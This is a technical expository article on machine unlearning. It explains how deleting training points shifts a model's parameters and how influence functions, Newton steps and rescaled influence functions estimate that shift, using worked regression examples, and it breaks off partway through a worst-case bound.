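# Measuring how much a trained model's parameters depend on individual training points, and what this means for machine unlearning

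## Deleting training data and the retrained model as the standard

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training data from a model after training. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work aimed to let people withdraw their personal data. Unlearning depends on a question that statisticians have studied for much longer, which is how much a fitted model would change if some of its data had never been included. The jackknife of the 1950s and Cook's regression diagnostics of the 1970s already addressed this question, as Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) recount in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. Exact formulas exist for linear models but not for neural networks, whose training is random enough that even retraining without the data gives an imprecise answer.

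A model, in this sense, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. The numbers are its parameters, a vector θ of length d, and training is the search for good values. Take n training points, for instance n photographs with their correct labels. Each point i has a loss ℓ_i(θ), which is small when the model with parameters θ predicts that point well and large when it predicts it badly. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss:

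θ̂ = the θ that minimises ℓ_1(θ) + ℓ_2(θ) + … + ℓ_n(θ)

Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) set up the unlearning problem in this form in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. Dividing the sum by n gives the average loss L(θ), which has its minimum at the same θ.

A model with a single parameter θ shows why deleting training data does not remove its effect. Let the training points be numbers x_1, …, x_n, and let the loss of each be half its squared distance from θ, ½(θ − x_i)². The total loss is smallest when θ is the mean, so training on 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 gives θ̂ = 10. Deleting the 30 from the file leaves θ̂ at 10 until someone recomputes it. Anyone who has θ̂ and the other four numbers, and knows there were five, can work out the missing one as 5 × 10 − 20 = 30. Recovering a record from a model with millions of parameters is much harder, but the record's effect persists for the same reason. All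 n points helped to determine the parameters, and deleting a file does not change them.

The first reason for removing the effect was legal. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data on certain grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists withdrawn consent and unlawful processing among them. Erasure is among the most frequently exercised data protection rights, according to the EDPB (2026), the European board of national data protection regulators. In *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the law firm CMS reads the board's 2024 opinion as meaning that regulators might order a developer who trained on unlawfully obtained data to retrain the model. Another reason is security. An attacker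 may have planted corrupted examples in the training set, and *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists removing such poisoned data among the main uses of unlearning. Copyright is a newer reason, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points to lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta.

### The retrained model

The k training points that someone wants to delete form the forget set F, and the n − k points that stay form the retain set R. Running the same training procedure on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, with parameters θ̂_R. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) notes that researchers widely regard retraining as the gold standard. The reason is that a model never trained on the forget set cannot depend on it. The parameter shift, θ̂_R − θ̂, is the retrained model's parameters minus the original model's.

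In the example the forget set is the single number 30, the retrained model is the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which is 5, and the parameter shift is −5. In general, deleting x_i from n numbers with mean m moves the mean by

(n·m − x_i)/(n − 1) − m = (m − x_i)/(n − 1)

The shift depends on how far the point is from the mean and how many other points there are. Deleting the 8 instead of the 30 moves the mean by only +0.5. Deleting a 30 from a thousand numbers with mean 10 moves it by about −0.02. Deleting a point equal to the mean doesn't change the mean at all, so a tiny shift is no evidence that a point was absent from the training data.

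A model retrained without the deleted examples may still predict them correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes in which the forget set is two circles and a star. The retrained model still predicts the deleted circles correctly because several other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the deleted star wrong because stars are scarcer. If retraining is the standard, unlearning should remove only the additional performance that came from training on the forget set, so a procedure that made the model fail on all three shapes would not match the retrained model on the circles.

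The retrained model is also the wrong reference for some jobs that people call unlearning. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous skill from a language model usually cannot list every document that contributed to it, and a model retrained without the listed documents might keep the skill. Triantafillou and colleagues would rename the deletion problem "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set. The two papers disagree about the name, but both define the deletion problem by comparison with the model retrained on the retain set.

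### Gradient, Hessian and strong convexity

The shift in the mean has a simple formula because the mean's loss is simple. For other models, the shift depends on the shape of the loss around its minimum. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of the d first derivatives of the loss, and its j-th entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the j-th parameter grows. At an ordinary minimum, the gradient is zero. The gradients of the individual points, g_i = ∇ℓ_i(θ̂), are mostly nonzero there, but they sum to zero. Without point i, the remaining gradients sum to −g_i. The average loss over the retain set therefore has gradient −g_i/(n − 1) at the old parameters, so its minimum lies elsewhere unless g_i is zero.

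How far away it lies depends on curvature. The Hessian H(θ) = ∇²L(θ) is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, and it gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a direction v of length 1, the number vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. In a strongly curved direction a short step brings the gradient back to zero, while a flat direction needs a long one. A loss is strongly convex with constant λ > 0 if its curvature is at least λ everywhere and in every direction:

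vᵀH(θ)v ≥ λ‖v‖² for all θ and all v

Such a loss has a single minimum, and at distance r from that minimum its gradient has length at least λr. Applied to the average loss over the retain set, this limits how far the deletion of one point can move the model:

‖θ̂_R − θ̂‖ ≤ ‖g_i‖ / (λ(n − 1))

For the mean, g_i is m − x_i and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so λ = 1 and the bound equals the exact shift. For most models, the bound is larger than the exact shift.

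Here, λ always refers to the average loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins use the summed loss, whose Hessian is n times as large. If the average loss over 10,000 points has λ = 0.01, the summed loss has curvature of at least 100. Using a formula from one convention in the other without converting it introduces an error of at least a factor of n.

Strong convexity is a demanding assumption that even logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, does not satisfy over the whole parameter space. As the parameters grow, the predictions approach certainty and the curvature decays towards zero. The usual fix is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, which raises the curvature by λ everywhere. But in practice λ tends to be very small, as Rubinstein and Hopkins point out, and a bound with λ in the denominator may then be too large to be useful. Neural networks are not even convex.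 Their loss has many minima, and where training ends up depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so the retrained model is one draw from a distribution of possible models.

### Three distances that are easily confused

An unlearning procedure takes the original model and returns new parameters, θ_U, which should be close to θ̂_R. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the parameters of the original, retrained and unlearned models separate superscripts, which is useful because the distances between them mean different things. Suppose two procedures try to delete the 30 from the five numbers, and one returns 5.2 and the other 14.8.

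| Distance | What it measures | Procedure returning 5.2 | Procedure returning 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original to retrained model | How much the forget set mattered | 5 | 5 |
| Unlearned to retrained model | How well the unlearning worked | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Original to unlearned model | How much the procedure changed | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Both procedures moved the mean by 4.8, so the distance from the original to the unlearned model is the same for both, even though one moved the mean almost to the right place and the other moved it the wrong way. This distance alone can't show whether unlearning worked, since adding random noise to the parameters could make it as large as one liked. The mistake of relying on it is easy to find in the literature. For example, Xu and colleagues say in their survey that the completeness of an erasure should be measured by comparing the model before and after unlearning.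 Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, instead use the distance between the unlearned and the retrained model, which they call verification error.

Verification error means little without the parameter shift, because a procedure that does nothing has a verification error equal to the length of the shift. If we delete the 8 from the five numbers and leave the model unchanged, the verification error is 0.5. With a million training points and one ordinary record in the forget set, doing nothing would appear to work very well. Dividing the verification error by the length of the shift helps, because doing nothing then always scores 1. The procedure that returned 5.2 scores 0.2/5 = 0.04.

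With more than one parameter, the result also depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a vector's length. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it treats all directions alike. The Hessian-weighted norm, ‖v‖_H = √(vᵀHv), gives more weight to directions where the loss curves more sharply. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its loss has curvature 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. An error of 0.1 in the first parameter has Euclidean length 0.1 and Hessian-weighted length 1. An error of 1 in the second has Euclidean length 1 and Hessian-weighted length 0.1. If the loss is quadratic, it rises by half the squared Hessian-weighted length, so the first error raises the loss by 0.5 and the second by only 0.005, although the second has ten times the Euclidean length.

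The Hessian-weighted norm is therefore the better guide to lost accuracy. Unlike the Euclidean norm, it also stays the same when someone converts an input from metres to millimetres. The Euclidean norm is easier to justify for privacy, because a person who holds the parameters can detect a change in a flat direction as easily as in a steep one. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove their general error bound for a family of weighted norms, but state their results for logistic regression in the Euclidean norm and plot their experiments in a norm weighted by the input data. Values measured in different norms can't be compared without a conversion. Strong convexity allows conversion in one direction only, since it ensures that the Euclidean length is at most the Hessian-weighted length divided by √λ.

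When two neural networks are far apart in either norm, we can infer little about how differently they behave. As their parameters approach each other, so do their outputs on any given input, but Thudi and colleagues note that similar outputs don't imply similar parameters. Reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, yet the distance between the original and reordered parameter vectors can be large.

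### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means that the procedure's result has the same probability distribution as the result of retraining. The definition concerns distributions because training is random. For the mean, applying the formula above to the stored n and m gives exactly the retrained model with a little arithmetic. For larger models, retraining from scratch is exact but takes a lot of computation, and the known shortcuts require preparation. One of them, SISA (sharding, isolation, slicing and aggregation), splits the data into separate shards and trains a sub-model on each, so only the sub-models whose shard held a deleted point need retraining. Xu and colleagues note that this requires extra storage and may make the model less accurate.

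Approximate unlearning adjusts the original parameters, and the result only has to be close to that of retraining, under a stated distance and tolerance. A widely used version is (ε, δ)-unlearning, which defines closeness as in differential privacy. When the forget set is small, a natural method is to restart the optimiser from θ̂ on the retain set, because the new minimum should be nearby. Maleki and colleagues warn that the resulting parameters may still carry information about the deleted points. Some methods therefore add random noise to hide this information, and choosing the amount of noise requires a bound on the remaining error.

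## Estimating the parameter shift with influence functions and Newton steps

Measuring the parameter shift directly requires retraining the model once for every forget set. Influence functions and Newton steps avoid this by estimating the shift from gradients and Hessians at the original parameters θ̂. Linear regression has an exact formula for the shift, which shows how far off each estimate is and why.

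### The exact formula for linear regression

In linear regression, each training point consists of a vector x_i of d inputs and a number y_i to predict. The model predicts x_iᵀθ, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y_i − x_iᵀθ)². The residual e_i = y_i − x_iᵀθ̂ is the error on point i after training. The gradient of the point's loss at θ̂ is g_i = −e_i x_i, and the Hessian of its loss is the d × d matrix x_i x_iᵀ, which does not depend on θ. Summing these matrices over all n points gives the Hessian of the summed loss, A = nH, where H is the Hessian of the average loss.

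Because the gradients sum to zero at the minimum, θ̂ solves Aθ̂ = b, where b is the sum of all the x_j y_j. The model retrained without point i solves the same equation with that point's terms missing:

(A − x_i x_iᵀ) θ̂_R = b − x_i y_i

Subtracting (A − x_i x_iᵀ)θ̂ from both sides leaves an equation for the shift:

(A − x_i x_iᵀ)(θ̂_R − θ̂) = −e_i x_i

To solve it, multiply the vector A⁻¹x_i by the matrix on the left. The result is x_i − x_i(x_iᵀA⁻¹x_i), which is (1 − h_i)x_i if we write h_i for the number x_iᵀA⁻¹x_i. The shift is therefore

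θ̂_R − θ̂ = −A⁻¹x_i e_i / (1 − h_i)

The formula works only when h_i is below 1. If h_i equals 1, the other points do not determine all the parameters, so retraining without point i has no unique solution.

Fitting a line through the origin with slope θ to four points at (1, 1) and one at (4, 8) gives A = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 20 and b = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 32 = 36, so the slope is 36/20 = 1.8. Removing the last point changes the slope to 4/4 = 1.0, a shift of −0.80. The last point has residual 8 − 4 × 1.8 = 0.8 and h = 16/20 = 0.8, so the formula gives the same shift, −(4 × 0.8/20)/(1 − 0.8) = −0.16/0.2 = −0.80.

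h_i is called the leverage of point i. Raising y_i by 1 and refitting raises the prediction at x_i by h_i. In the example, the last point has leverage 0.8, so its own y value contributes 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 of the 7.2 that the line predicts there. The leverages sum to d, so they average d/n. Here d is 1, and the four points at (1, 1) have leverage 0.05 each. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University treat a leverage above 2d/n as worryingly large, and that threshold is 0.4 in the example.

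A point with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, so its residual makes it look more ordinary than it is. All five residuals in the example have the same size, 0.8, yet the line fitted to the other four points misses the last one by 4. In general, according to course notes from the University of Washington, the retrained model's error on the deleted point is e_i/(1 − h_i). Here that is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

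A high-leverage point affects the fitted parameters only if its residual is nonzero. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it would still be 0.8 if the last point were at (4, 4). All five points would then lie on a line of slope 1, the residual would be zero, and deleting the point would not change the fitted line.

Statisticians summarise the deletion formula in two common diagnostics. DFBETA lists the change in each coefficient separately, by convention as the original value minus the retrained one, so the last point has a DFBETA of +0.80. This is the parameter shift itself with the sign reversed. There is one value for every pair of point and parameter, and Tulane University's *Lecture 19* (2025) notes their large number as a problem. Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, gives one number per point. It adds up the squared changes in all n predictions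 and divides by d times the estimated noise variance σ̂²:

D_i = e_i² h_i / (d σ̂² (1 − h_i)²)

In the example, σ̂² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − d, or 3.2/4 = 0.8. Deleting the last point changes four predictions by 0.8 and one by 3.2. The squares of these changes add up to 12.8, so Cook's distance is 12.8/0.8 = 16, compared with about 0.04 for each of the other points. The Tulane lecture suggests looking more closely at any point above 4/(n − d), which is 1 here. Apart from a constant factor, Cook's distance is the squared length of the parameter shift in the Hessian-weighted norm.

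### The influence function

For most other losses there is no exact formula, because the Hessian changes as the parameters move. The influence function estimates the shift by reducing the weight of the forget set gradually. Suppose every point in the retain set R keeps weight 1 and every point in the forget set F has weight 1 − t. Let θ(t) be the parameters that minimise the weighted loss. At t = 0 they are the original parameters θ̂, and at t = 1 they are the retrained parameters θ̂_R. For every t in between, the weighted gradients sum to zero:

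Σ_R ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) + (1 − t) Σ_F ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to t, which appears both in the weight and inside θ(t):

[Σ_R ∇²ℓ_i(θ(t)) + (1 − t) Σ_F ∇²ℓ_i(θ(t))] θ′(t) − Σ_F ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) = 0

At t = 0 the matrix in brackets is nH, the Hessian of the full summed loss, and the last sum is g_F, the sum of the forget set's gradients at θ̂. The parameters therefore start to move at the rate θ′(0) = (nH)⁻¹g_F. The influence function assumes that they keep moving at this rate until t = 1:

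θ̂_R − θ̂ ≈ (nH)⁻¹ g_F

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, H has an inverse, and training has reached the minimum. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reaches the same estimate by adding a small weight ε to one point's loss and then setting ε = −1/n. Some texts define influence as the effect of adding a point, which reverses the sign.

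The idea goes back to Louis Jaeckel, who called it the infinitesimal jackknife in a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, and to Frank Hampel, who used it in 1974 to study how robust estimators are to bad data. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace a precursor, the von Mises expansion, to the 1940s.

In the example, the last point's gradient is −0.8 × 4 = −3.2 and nH is 20, so the influence function estimate of the shift is −3.2/20 = −0.16, but the true shift is −0.80. The error can be explained by how the slope changes as the last point is removed. When that point has weight 1 − t, the slope is exactly (36 − 32t)/(20 − 16t).

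| Share of the last point's weight removed (t) | Exact slope | Slope predicted by the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.72 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.64 |

The slope barely moves at first because the last point still has most of its weight and holds the line in place. More than half of the total shift occurs as the final quarter of the weight is removed. The influence function extrapolates from the speed at the start of the path, which is 0.16, but the speed rises to 4 by the end.

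The full Hessian includes the curvature contributed by the deleted point, although Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the resistance of the other training points to a deletion. In the example, 16 of the 20 units of curvature come from the deleted point, so the estimate divides by 20 even though only 4 units remain after the deletion. This is why influence functions usually predict too small a shift. For a single point in linear regression, the influence function equals the deletion formula without its factor 1/(1 − h_i), which is 5 when h_i = 0.8.

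### The Newton step

Newton's method looks for the minimum of a function by replacing the function with a quadratic that has the same gradient and Hessian at the current position, and jumping to the minimum of that quadratic. To estimate a deletion, apply one such step to the retained loss, starting from θ̂. Since all n gradients sum to zero at θ̂, the gradients of the retain set sum to −g_F. Write H_R for the Hessian of the average loss over the n − k retained points. After a move of Δ, the summed gradient of the retained loss is approximately

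−g_F + (n − k)H_R Δ

Setting this to zero gives the Newton step:

θ̂_R − θ̂ ≈ ((n − k)H_R)⁻¹ g_F

The Newton step differs from the influence function only in its matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the forget set. In the example, the matrix is 20 − 16 = 4, so the Newton step is −3.2/4 = −0.80, which is exactly the true shift.

The Newton step is exact when every loss is quadratic, however many points are deleted. The gradient is then a linear function of θ, so the expression for the gradient after a move of Δ is exact and its zero is the true minimum. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the error of the Newton step involves only third and higher derivatives of the loss, which are zero for a quadratic. The influence function is inexact even for quadratic losses, because its error also comes from using the Hessian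 for all the training points instead of the Hessian for those that remain.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. In *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, Sun and Valaee (2026) define the influence function with the Hessian of the retained loss, and treat the full Hessian as a further approximation for small forget sets. Their formula is the Newton step, so an accuracy figure for "influence functions" means little unless the reader knows which Hessian was used.

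A model of a biased coin shows what happens when the loss is not quadratic. Let θ be the log-odds of heads, the quantity that logistic regression models. After 8 heads and 2 tails, θ̂ = log(8/2) ≈ 1.39 and the predicted probability of heads is p = 0.8. Deleting one of the tails gives log(8/1) ≈ 2.08, a shift of 0.69. The deleted tail has gradient p = 0.8, and each toss contributes curvature p(1 − p) = 0.16. The influence function therefore predicts a shift of 0.8/(10 × 0.16) = 0.50, and the Newton step predicts 0.8/(9 × 0.16) ≈ 0.56. Both are too small because they use the curvature at p = 0.8, and the curvature falls as p rises to its new value of 8/9. A second Newton step from the new position brings the total to about 0.69. Repeating the step until the parameters stop moving amounts to retraining on the remaining data, starting from the original parameters.

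Daryl Pregibon introduced the one-step estimate for logistic regression in 1981 and found it remarkably accurate for single deletions. Breheny writes in *Logistic regression*, a set of course slides on diagnostics, that the one-step estimates are usually good but may be far off when one point has a very large influence. This is a drawback for unlearning, because those are the points whose deletion matters most.

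### Cost, and whether the estimates add up

Computing and inverting the full Hessian takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations, according to Koh and Liang. Influence functions require this only once. Each training point then has a fixed estimate, (nH)⁻¹g_i, and the estimate for a forget set is the sum of the estimates for its members. To find the 50 points whose removal would most increase one coefficient, one can compute the estimated change in that coefficient for each of the n points and take the 50 largest, without trying any combinations.

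The Newton step has neither advantage. Each forget set has its own matrix H_R and needs a new inverse. A dataset of 1,000 points contains 499,500 pairs, so estimating the effect of deleting every pair takes one inverse with influence functions and 499,500 with Newton steps. In linear and logistic regression, deleting a point changes the Hessian by a rank-one matrix, so the Woodbury formula can update the old inverse by solving a system of k equations. This takes little compute when k is much smaller than d. But the estimates for individual points still do not sum to the estimate for the group, so finding the most influential group still requires searching over combinations.

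Additivity holds for the estimated parameters and for any quantity approximated as linear in them, such as the change in a test prediction. Koh and colleagues point out that it fails for the change in total loss on the deleted points, because the forget set determines which losses are summed.

Influence functions have remained popular partly because they often rank the effects of deletions correctly even when they get the size wrong. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and predicted how removing single images would change the loss on a misclassified test image. For the 500 images with the largest predicted effects, the predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Koh and colleagues then set a harder test on five datasets by removing groups of similar points, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They built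 1,700 groups per dataset, for instance by clustering the points or choosing ones that strongly influenced the same test prediction. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. On the datasets where they computed it, the Newton step estimated the size of the effect much more accurately, though with more error on a dataset of diabetes patients.

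A good ranking is enough to find mislabelled examples, but unlearning also has to move the parameters by the right amount. In the example, an update of −0.16 would leave the slope at 1.64 and remove only a fifth of the deleted point's effect.

### Rescaled influence functions

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a compromise between influence functions and Newton steps. They compute the Newton step for deleting each training point alone, then sum these steps over the forget set to estimate the parameter shift. The estimates are therefore additive, and each single-point step excludes the curvature of the deleted point.

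For linear and logistic regression this costs hardly more than the ordinary influence function, because the single-point Newton step is the influence function multiplied by 1/(1 − h_i). In logistic regression the leverage is

h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) x_iᵀ(nH)⁻¹x_i

where p_i is the predicted probability for point i. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is the curvature of the point's loss, so a point that the model classifies with near certainty has little leverage even if its inputs are unusual. In the coin example every toss has leverage 0.1, and 0.50/(1 − 0.1) gives the Newton step of 0.56.

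Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regression with two classes. The inputs were word counts for the emails and features from a pretrained neural network for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Parameters d | Training points n | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Car or truck | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
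| DogFish | Dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

The last column indicates how much the rescaling can matter. Without a penalty on the parameters, leverage averages d/n. At the average leverage, the factor 1/(1 − h) would be about 1.01 for IMDB and 1.47 for ESC-50. DogFish has more parameters than training points, so it needs a penalty to have a unique minimum, and the penalty lowers the leverages.

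On the first five datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, chosen at random, by similarity or by estimated influence. They retrained the model each time and compared the actual changes in test predictions, test loss and loss on the training data with the estimates. They report the accuracy in scatter plots and give no average error. In nearly all of the plots, the rescaled estimates lie close to the actual changes and agree with the full Newton step, while the ordinary influence functions underestimate the changes. Some error remains on ESC-50. When they varied the size of the training set on IMDB, the two kinds of influence function agreed when n was much larger than d, and the ordinary one became less accurate as n shrank. The two also agreed on DogFish under a strong penalty, because most of the curvature then comes from the penalty and does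 not change when points are removed.

These results help explain why ordinary influence functions rank groups so well. The factor 1/(1 − h_i) is never below 1. If it is similar for most points, the ordinary estimates are too small by roughly the same proportion, so their scale is wrong but their order is correct. The order can also be wrong if the factors differ. On CatDog, the factors differed so much between groups chosen in different ways that a group with a larger predicted effect sometimes had a smaller actual one.

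Another experiment added a mislabelled test image, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the AutoTruck training set. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate how much removing this image would change the model's output on it, while the rescaled version's estimates were much closer.

The rescaled estimate treats each deleted point separately, so it fails when deleted points reinforce one another. Suppose the example has a second copy of the point (4, 8), and the forget set contains both copies. The slope is 68/36 ≈ 1.89 with both copies and again 1.0 without them.

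| Estimate | Deleting (4, 8) from the five points | Deleting both copies from the six points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shift | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Influence function | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Rescaled influence function | −0.80 | −0.18 |
| Newton step | −0.80 | −0.89 |

Each copy seems unimportant by itself because the other would hold the line in place. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem about their method excludes this case by assuming that different points have nearly unrelated gradients and Hessians, which they expect in high dimensions. One person's records may well resemble each other, so anyone handling a deletion request should check this assumption before relying on it. The method did not generally break down in their experiments, which included clusters of neighbouring points. This suggests that ordinary similarity does less harm than exact duplication.

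In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) correct the influence function for groups in another way, by adding the second-order term of the expansion in the training points' weights. For linear models, this improved the correlation between estimated and true effects across group sizes. The second-order term contains interactions between the deleted points, so the estimate for a group is no longer the sum of the estimates for its individual points.

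### Approximating the inverse Hessian in large models

All of these methods involve the inverse of a d × d matrix. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹² entries and takes 4 terabytes to store at four bytes per entry. Koh and Liang brought influence functions into wide use in machine learning by avoiding this matrix. The estimate requires only the product H⁻¹v for some vector v, such as the sum of the deleted gradients. A technique that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes the product Hv for any v in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without forming H.

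The first of their two methods for computing H⁻¹v from products with H is conjugate gradients. H⁻¹v is the vector s that minimises ½sᵀHs − vᵀs, and the algorithm improves s step by step, using one product with H each time. An exact answer can take d steps, but far fewer often give a good approximation. Each step still requires a pass through the whole training set.

Their second method samples training points instead. It starts with s_0 = v and repeats

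s_j = v + (I − Ĥ)s_{j−1}

where I is the identity matrix and Ĥ is the Hessian of one randomly chosen point's loss. If Ĥ were always equal to H, the iteration would converge to H⁻¹v, provided that one first scales the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. If H = 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but after 100 steps the iteration has only reached about 64. Flat directions therefore converge slowly, and stopping early underestimates the movement along them. On MNIST, Koh and Liang got accurate results by averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps. Later work found the method unreliable for deep networks, as Sun and Valaee recount.

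For still larger models, researchers replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix. Kronecker-factored curvature handles each layer of a neural network separately and ignores the curvature between layers. Take a layer that multiplies 1,000 inputs by a weight matrix to produce 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. The gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weight matrix is the product saᵀ, where a is the vector of inputs to the layer and s is the gradient with respect to its outputs. If a and s are statistically independent, two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices suffice to describe the whole block: C_in, the average of aaᵀ, and C_out, the average of ssᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of the block then becomes

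V → C_out⁻¹ V C_in⁻¹

where V is the vector v for this layer, arranged in the shape of the weight matrix. Inverting two matrices of side 1,000 takes on the order of 10⁹ operations, and inverting one of side a million takes 10¹⁸. The independence assumption is false in general. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions that the two small matrices define but measures the curvature along each of them afresh. Sun and Valaee report that EK-FAC has extended influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters. Another technique, Arnoldi iteration, which works with a small set of dominant directions, has reached image models with 300 million.

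These shortcuts add error to an estimate that is already inexact. Even with a perfect inverse, the influence function's estimate in the five-point example is too small by a factor of five. Sun and Valaee propose a way to avoid the error from these shortcuts when a model has far more parameters than training data. They rewrite the problem so that the number of unknowns is the number of retained points times the number of outputs. They trained one network, with about 2.9 million parameters and ten outputs, on 2,000 images, so the system has fewer than 20,000 unknowns after a deletion, and it shrinks further as the forget set grows. The method was faster than solving for the parameters directly, and its result was a similar distance from the retrained model. However, the network must behave almost like a linear function of its parameters throughout training. A strong penalty on moving away from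 the starting parameters can enforce this, but it reduced test accuracy in their experiments.

Neural networks raise a further problem, because the Hessian usually has directions of zero or negative curvature when training stops. It may then have no inverse, or its inverse may point the estimate towards higher loss. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + μI for a small positive number μ, adding μ to the curvature in every direction.

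| Curvature | Movement without damping | Movement with μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| −0.005 | −200 | 200 |

Damping barely changes the estimated shift in steep directions, halves it where the curvature equals μ, and reverses its sign where the curvature is slightly negative. The damped estimate corresponds to a different retraining problem, in which the loss includes a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² for moving away from the current parameters. A larger μ makes the calculation more stable and the predicted shift smaller. Because a deletion can move the parameters furthest in flat directions, the choice of μ can determine most of the shift's estimated Euclidean length.

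Koh and Liang tried damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. Its training had not converged after 500,000 steps and its Hessian had directions without positive curvature, so they used μ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing each image and continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. Retraining from new random parameters is a harder test, because the network may end up in a different minimum.

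## How the shift grows with the number of removed points

Deleting k points rarely moves a model k times as far as deleting one. When the deleted points pull the parameters in different directions, most of their effects cancel. When they pull in the same direction, the effects add up. The mean of n numbers shows both cases. If the deleted numbers have mean m_F, deleting them moves the mean from m by

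k(m − m_F)/(n − k)

If we draw 10,000 numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and delete a random forget set of 100, the mean of the deleted numbers typically differs from the overall mean m by about 1/√100 = 0.1. The overall mean then shifts by about 100 × 0.1/9,900 ≈ 0.001. Deleting the 100 largest numbers instead, whose mean is about 2.67, shifts it by about 100 × 2.67/9,900 ≈ 0.027.

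| Numbers deleted (k) | Typical shift, random forget set | Shift from deleting the k largest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0034 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.027 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 0.195 | 58 |

Every tenfold increase in k multiplies the shift from removing random numbers by about √10 ≈ 3.2. It multiplies the shift from removing the largest numbers by between 7 and 9, less than ten because each further number is less extreme than the ones before it.

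The same two laws hold for other models. To a first approximation, the shift is the inverse Hessian times g_F, the sum of the deleted points' gradients. The squared length of that sum is

‖g_F‖² = Σ ‖g_i‖² + Σ g_iᵀg_j

where the first sum runs over the k deleted points and the second over the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different deleted points. Since the gradients of all n training points sum to zero at θ̂, the product g_iᵀg_j for a random pair is close to zero on average. Only the first sum remains, so if a typical gradient has length G, the total has length of about √k·G. If instead all the deleted gradients are the same, every product equals G² and the total has length kG.

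Real forget sets usually lie between these two cases. Suppose the products average 0.05·G², which is a weak similarity. The squared length is then G²(k + 0.05·k(k − 1)), so the length grows roughly as √k for small k and as k once k is well above 20. For 100 points the total has length 24G, compared with 10G for unrelated points and 100G for identical ones. A hundred photographs of one person probably have more similar gradients than photographs of a hundred strangers, so the shift depends on which records are deleted as well as how many.

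The mean of 10,000 such numbers is typically 0.01 away from the true mean of the distribution, a distance called the standard error. Deleting 100 of the numbers at random moves the mean by 0.1 standard errors, and deleting k of n numbers at random moves it by √(k/n) standard errors. Deleting the 100 largest moves it by 2.7 standard errors.

### A bound for the worst case

A guarantee for every forget set of size k has to cover aligned gradients too. Let L, written without an argument, be an upper limit on the length of any training point's gradient at θ̂, where each point's loss includes its share of any penalty. Write f for the average loss over the retain set. The retained gradients sum to −g_F at θ̂, so ∇f(θ̂) = −g_F/(n − k). The k deleted gradients together have length at most kL, so

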